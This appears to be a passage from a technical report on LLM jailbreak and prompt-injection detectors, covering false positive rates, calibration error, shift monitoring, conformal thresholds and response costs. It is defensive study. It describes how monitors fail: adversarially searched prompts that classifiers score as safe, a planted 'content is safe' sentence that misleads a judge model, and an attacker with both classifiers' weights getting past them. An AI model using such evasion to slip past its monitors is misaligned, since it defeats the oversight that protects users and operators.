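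The gap between the intended and actual false positive rates can be much larger. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studies jailbreak detectors that read an LLM's internal signals. One of them, MTK, compares the activations for a prompt with those for 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. The researchers set its threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a tidy collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, MTK flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts when it guarded Llama-2, 11.6% with Llama-3, 27.2% with Mistral and 25.2% with Vicuna. Calibrating on only 200 prompts could explain a rise to about 9%, but not to 27%.

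Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate closer to its target, but most attacks in some families then went undetected, even where the AUC was high. Changing the reference prompts to improve detection of one family could worsen it for others.

Liu's results for agents show that the rate at which a classifier flags text can depend heavily on the kind of text. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of harmless tool results from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. PIGuard gave its highest score, 1.00, to a tool's confirmation that it had updated a password, so raising the threshold would not have let that message through.

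Liu also found that detectors with few false alarms on AgentDojo's tool results tended to have few on τ-bench's. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely, was 0.67 for false positive rates but only 0.28 for recall at a 1% false positive rate. Operators can therefore learn a good deal about false alarms by replaying known harmless tool calls, which requires no attacks or LLM. However, they cannot assume that the detector that catches the most attacks on one agent will also catch the most on another.

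### Calibration

An operator who wants to treat a score of 0.6 differently from one of 0.95 needs scores that can be read as probabilities. A detector is well calibrated if about 60% of the texts that score about 0.6 are attacks, and the same holds for other scores. Calibration is separate from ranking, so a detector that gives every text the base rate as its score is perfectly calibrated but can't tell attacks from benign texts.

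Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) explains why the calculation sorts texts into groups of similar confidence: a finite sample has too few texts with exactly the same value. For a detector's scores, with N texts in total and n_m in group m,

ECE = sum over m of (n_m / N) × | share of attacks in group m − average score in group m |

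Take 1,000 texts whose scores fall into three ranges.

| Scores | Texts | Average score | Attacks | Share of attacks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 900 | 0.01 | 27 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 60 | 0.45 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 40 | 0.95 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

ECE = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.30 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.040

The error is only 0.04 even though the detector gave 27 of the 70 attacks a score near 0.01. Those attacks barely affect the total because they are in the lowest group with 873 harmless texts.

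Calibration also depends on how common attacks are. If attacks and harmless texts each look the same in use as they did in testing, the odds that a text is an attack change by the ratio of the base rates:

odds in use = odds in testing × [p_use / (1 − p_use)] ÷ [p_test / (1 − p_test)]

A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that a text is an attack. If the score was calibrated on a test set that was half attacks, but only 100 in a million texts are attacks in use, the odds become 99 × 0.0001, or about 0.01, so a text with that score is an attack about 1% of the time.

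### Misses with high confidence

*Confidently Wrong* measured how scores change when the attacks change but the threshold stays fixed. It set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a public collection of direct injections, then used the same threshold on other sources. The detectors were ProtectAI v2, the two sizes of PromptGuard 2, and Qwen2.5-7B as a prompted judge. In documents, a harmful instruction concerns fraud or misinformation, while a hijack replaces the task with a harmless-looking one, such as translating the answer.

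| Detector | Direct injections missed | Jailbreaks missed | Harmful instructions in documents missed | Hijacks in documents missed | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 54.8% | 13.6% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| PromptGuard 2, 86 million | 53.2% | 1.0% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| PromptGuard 2, 22 million | 83.7% | 8.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 31.2% | 8.1% | 46.7% | 80.5% | 0.1% |

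The four also flagged between 2.9% and 46% of NotInject's harmless sentences.

The paper's main measure, severity, is a detector's average confidence that the attacks it missed are harmless. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to compute it. These values are high partly because the thresholds are low. The three released detectors had thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, and a detector with a threshold of 0.004 calls any attack it misses harmless with confidence above 0.996. The paper notes this and reports that missed attacks scored about 0.001 to 0.007 on average, so many were well below the threshold.

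The paper also computes the calibration error on attacks alone. For the larger PromptGuard 2 on harmful instructions, ECE was 0.062 over all texts and 0.907 over the attacks. When every text in the sample is an attack, the share of attacks is 1 in every group, so the error equals one minus their average score. Even a perfectly calibrated detector therefore gets a high value if attacks are rare and hard to recognise. Still, the 0.907 means that these attacks scored only about 0.09 on average, which an operator could not have learned from the overall ECE of 0.062.

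Resetting the threshold on harmless documents did not fix the released detectors. ProtectAI v2 then missed 98% to 99% of the injections in documents, because harmless documents scored so high that the threshold had to rise to 1.0. The larger PromptGuard 2 missed 68% of the harmful instructions and 96% of the hijacks. The judge, by contrast, had an AUC of 0.909 on hijacks, so it mostly ranked them above harmless documents, and its 0.1% false positive rate left room for a lower threshold. The paper calls the judge's problem purely a failure of calibration, but it gives no recall for the judge at a better threshold, and an AUC of 0.909 doesn't guarantee high recall at a 1% false positive rate. The paper suggests training detectors with an extra penalty for confident misses but does not test this.

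On two small open models, the injections that the two larger detectors missed succeeded about as often (38% to 44% of the time) as those they caught (37% to 46%).

### Monitoring the scores

Operators rarely learn the true labels of live traffic in time to count errors, but they can watch the classifier's scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor for this setting.

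1. Store a reference window of scores from normal traffic and do not change it.
2. Keep the most recent 100 or 200 scores.
3. After each new text, compare the two sets. For every possible score x, take the share of reference scores at or below x and the share of recent scores at or below x, and find the largest difference.
4. Raise an alarm if that difference exceeds a limit. To set the limit, run the monitor on 50 streams of normal traffic, record the largest difference in each, and take the 97th percentile.

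The difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max over x of | F_recent(x) − F_reference(x) |

If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 and only 70% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.25.

Leong tested a monitor that raises an alarm when incoming prompts shift, using four classifiers of harmful prompts and streams of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. In 694 of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. It never missed a change, and the other 106 runs failed because an alarm came too early or on the matching stream. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 texts. In a smaller test with real jailbreak prompts, the monitor succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, with an average delay of 32.6 texts.

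The test was easy in that the traffic switched abruptly from all harmless to mostly harmful. When Leong simulated a stream with only some shifted texts, they had to make up 20% of the traffic for the monitor to raise an alarm in at least 80% of runs. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, worked with 4% but took about 930 texts. An assistant that receives 100 attacks per million texts is far below either level. The monitor can detect a new kind of traffic or a flood of attacks, but not a single malicious email.

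Monitoring a classifier's scores can also miss successful evasion. Leong took 22 prompts that an automated search had altered until a DeBERTa classifier scored them as safe. Most then scored about 0.01, like ordinary harmless text, and the monitor on that classifier detected them in only 2 of 40 runs. Llama Guard 3, which the search had not targeted, gave the same prompts high scores, and its monitor detected them in 14 of 40 runs.

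Harmless variety in the traffic causes false alarms. When Leong mixed code, creative writing and long conversations into the normal traffic, the monitor's false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative mixture brought it down to 2.6%.

### Resetting the threshold after an alarm

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a cutoff with a guaranteed error rate, ε, under certain conditions.

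1. Take n texts with known labels. For each, compute one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. This is the text's nonconformity, and it is high when the classifier was wrong.
2. Sort these values and let q be the one at position (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 texts and ε = 10%, it is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new text, keep every label whose nonconformity is at most q.
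4. If exactly one label remains, act on it. If both or neither remain, hand the text to another check.

Suppose a text has an attack score of 0.7. Its nonconformity is 0.3 for "attack" and 0.7 for "harmless". Only "attack" remains if q is 0.4, but both labels remain if q is 0.75.

The labels kept include the correct one at least 90% of the time, as long as new texts come from the same distribution as the n labelled ones. If the distribution shifts, the guarantee no longer holds. Leong tested a remedy that gives more weight to labelled texts that resemble the new traffic, using a logistic regression trained to tell old texts from new ones by their internal representations.

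Reweighting worked poorly. When harmful prompts were reworded, the share of texts for which DeBERTa kept the correct label fell from 91% to 39.5%, and reweighting raised it to 78.5%. For the other three classifiers, the gain was at most 1.5 percentage points. Their representations have so many dimensions, compared with a few hundred examples, that the regression separated the labelled texts from the new ones perfectly and gave every labelled text the same minimum weight. On jailbreak prompts, compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised Llama Guard's share from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69.0% to 89.5%. Leong did not check this fix on the other shifts and presents the method as a heuristic without a guarantee. In these tests, every labelled text was harmless and every new one harmful, a harsher change than the method is meant for.

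An operator might reset the threshold to a quantile of the scores on recent, unlabelled traffic. If 2% of that traffic is attacks and they have the highest scores, a threshold that flags the top 1% lets half of them through. To avoid this, someone has to label a sample first so that attacks can be excluded from the calculation.

### What to do with an uncertain score

When a text is neither clearly harmless nor clearly an attack, a system can let it through with a warning, block it, ask a person, or pass it to a slower model. The best choice depends on the probability that the text is an attack and on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

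For a worked example, assume that a successful attack costs $500 and that blocking a harmless text costs $2 in lost work. A warning costs nothing and halves the chance that an attack succeeds. A person's check costs $1 and misses 10% of attacks. For the slower model, take Leong's figures for GPT-4o mini, which flagged 83.7% of 49 adversarial prompts and 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones, at $0.017 per thousand queries. The system blocks what it flags. The expected cost of passing a text to the model is then

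0.000017 + p × 0.163 × 500 + (1 − p) × 0.007 × 2

| Response | p = 0.1% | p = 2% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let through | $0.50 | $10.00 | $250.00 |
| Warn | $0.25 | $5.00 | $125.00 |
| Block | $2.00 | $1.96 | $1.00 |
| Ask a person | $1.05 | $2.00 | $26.00 |
| Pass to a slower model | $0.10 | $1.64 | $40.76 |

Blocking becomes cheaper than the slower model once p exceeds about 2.4%. Because a warning is free in this example, adding one always costs less than letting the text through without one, and below about 83 attacks per million texts it is the cheapest response. The calculation leaves out delay. A GPT-4o mini call took a median of 0.67 seconds in Leong's test, which matters little if only a few uncertain texts need the call but a lot if every tool result does. Auto mode similarly limits the delay by having its second stage read only what the first stage has blocked.

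The figure for the human reviewer is generous, because testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If the reviewer missed 86.4% of attacks, asking them would cost $9.64 at p = 2%, almost as much as letting the text through.

The slower model also has weaknesses. Reasoning models use part of their output allowance for thinking, and three that Leong tested returned no valid score in 100 attempts when limited to 16 tokens. A program that fills in a default score for an empty reply may pass or block everything, so the system should treat an empty reply as a failed check. The text being judged can also mislead the judge. When *Confidently Wrong* added a sentence telling the judge that the content was safe, the judge's miss rate rose from 70.8% to 80.9%. The larger PromptGuard 2's miss rate fell from 55.7% to 4.3% because the added sentence looked like an attack.

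None of these responses applies to an attack that scores 0.001, because the system does not treat that score as uncertain. A second classifier that reads every text can catch some of these attacks. Of 49 altered prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe, Llama Guard disagreed on 37 and another DeBERTa-based classifier disagreed on 46. In a separate experiment, an attacker with the weights of both classifiers got 6 of 13 prompts past the pair. Leong suggests having people review a sample of the texts that both classifiers pass. If one in 10,000 of those texts is an attack, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 texts to find one, assuming they recognise it.
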